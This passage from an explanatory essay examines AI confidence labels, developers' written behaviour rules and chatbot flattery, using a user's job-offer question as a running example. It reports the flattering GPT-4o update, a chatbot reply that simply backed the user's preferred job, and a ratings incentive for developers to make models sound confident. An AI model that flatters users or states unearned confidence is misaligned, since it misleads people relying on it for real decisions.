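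The researchers called a label well calibrated if it was high on a right suggestion or low on a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it was the other way round. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with well-calibrated labels and by only 2 on the others. On the researchers' odds-based measures, miscalibrated labels raised people's tendency to give up a right answer for a wrong suggestion about threefold (0.46 compared with 0.14 for well-calibrated labels) and their tendency to reject a right suggestion about twelvefold (6.29 compared with 0.54).

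Everyone saw both kinds of label from the same AI, so these figures don't compare a well-calibrated AI with a badly calibrated one. Calibration is normally a property of a set of answers. If an AI gives answers with 70% confidence and 70% of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated, even though the other 30% are confident mistakes. Fregosi and colleagues would count at least some of those mistakes as miscalibrated.

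The experiment does show that people follow the labels, even though these were hardly better than chance. They pointed the right way on 8 of 15 puzzles, excluding the five marked "medium". The two kinds of label appeared on different puzzles, in a fixed order, so some of the 18-point gap may also reflect how hard the puzzles were.

Participants rated the AI's help as more useful when its confidence was high than when it was low (2.48 compared with 1.87 out of 4). Calibration affected these ratings much less (2.21 compared with 2.09). This would give a developer who wanted good ratings a reason to make the AI sound confident.

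A label can help only if someone has checked it against outcomes, and nobody can do that for the job offers. If a chatbot told the woman that it was 85% sure the smaller company was right for her, the number would look like a measurement, and she might take it as strong approval.

### Developers' written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how each company wants its models to behave. Written rules can give trainers and testers a standard, but they don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI already had such rules when it released the flattering GPT-4o update.

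A model could also follow a rule against flattery and still leave many users feeling approved of, since even Cheng and colleagues' raters often disagreed about whether a reply was neutral. None of the experiments described here compares a developer's rules with what users thought a reply meant. The experiment proposed earlier for authority statements could be adapted to do this by using replies written under different rules instead of the added sentences.

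### The job-offer reply, rewritten

Instead of listing five points in favour of the smaller company, the chatbot could have replied:

> The pay, commute, wider duties, likely promotion and manager are all reasons to take this job, but some are less certain than they look. Wider duties can mean that a team is short of staff, a likely promotion may not happen, and a manager you liked at the interview may move on. You haven't told me about the other company. What does it offer on the same five points, and what does it offer that this job doesn't? Before you answer, it may help to note down which of these things matter most to you.

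The reply gives evidence on both sides, as evaluative AI would, and its fourth sentence is a scope statement. Its question brings in the other company, which she hadn't mentioned in her request. It gives no verdict or confidence figure because the chatbot has no good basis for either. It also doesn't remind her that the decision is hers. The suggestion to note down what matters is the least tested part of the reply.

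Her preference is still in the conversation and may affect which drawbacks the chatbot mentions and how strongly it states them. A new conversation that left out her choice would avoid this.

The better reply also requires more effort from her. She asked for an analysis and got some doubts, two questions and a small task. If she had compared the jobs carefully before opening the chat, much of this would waste her time and might make her doubt a good decision. She might also read the first sentence, find all five of her reasons in it, and stop reading.
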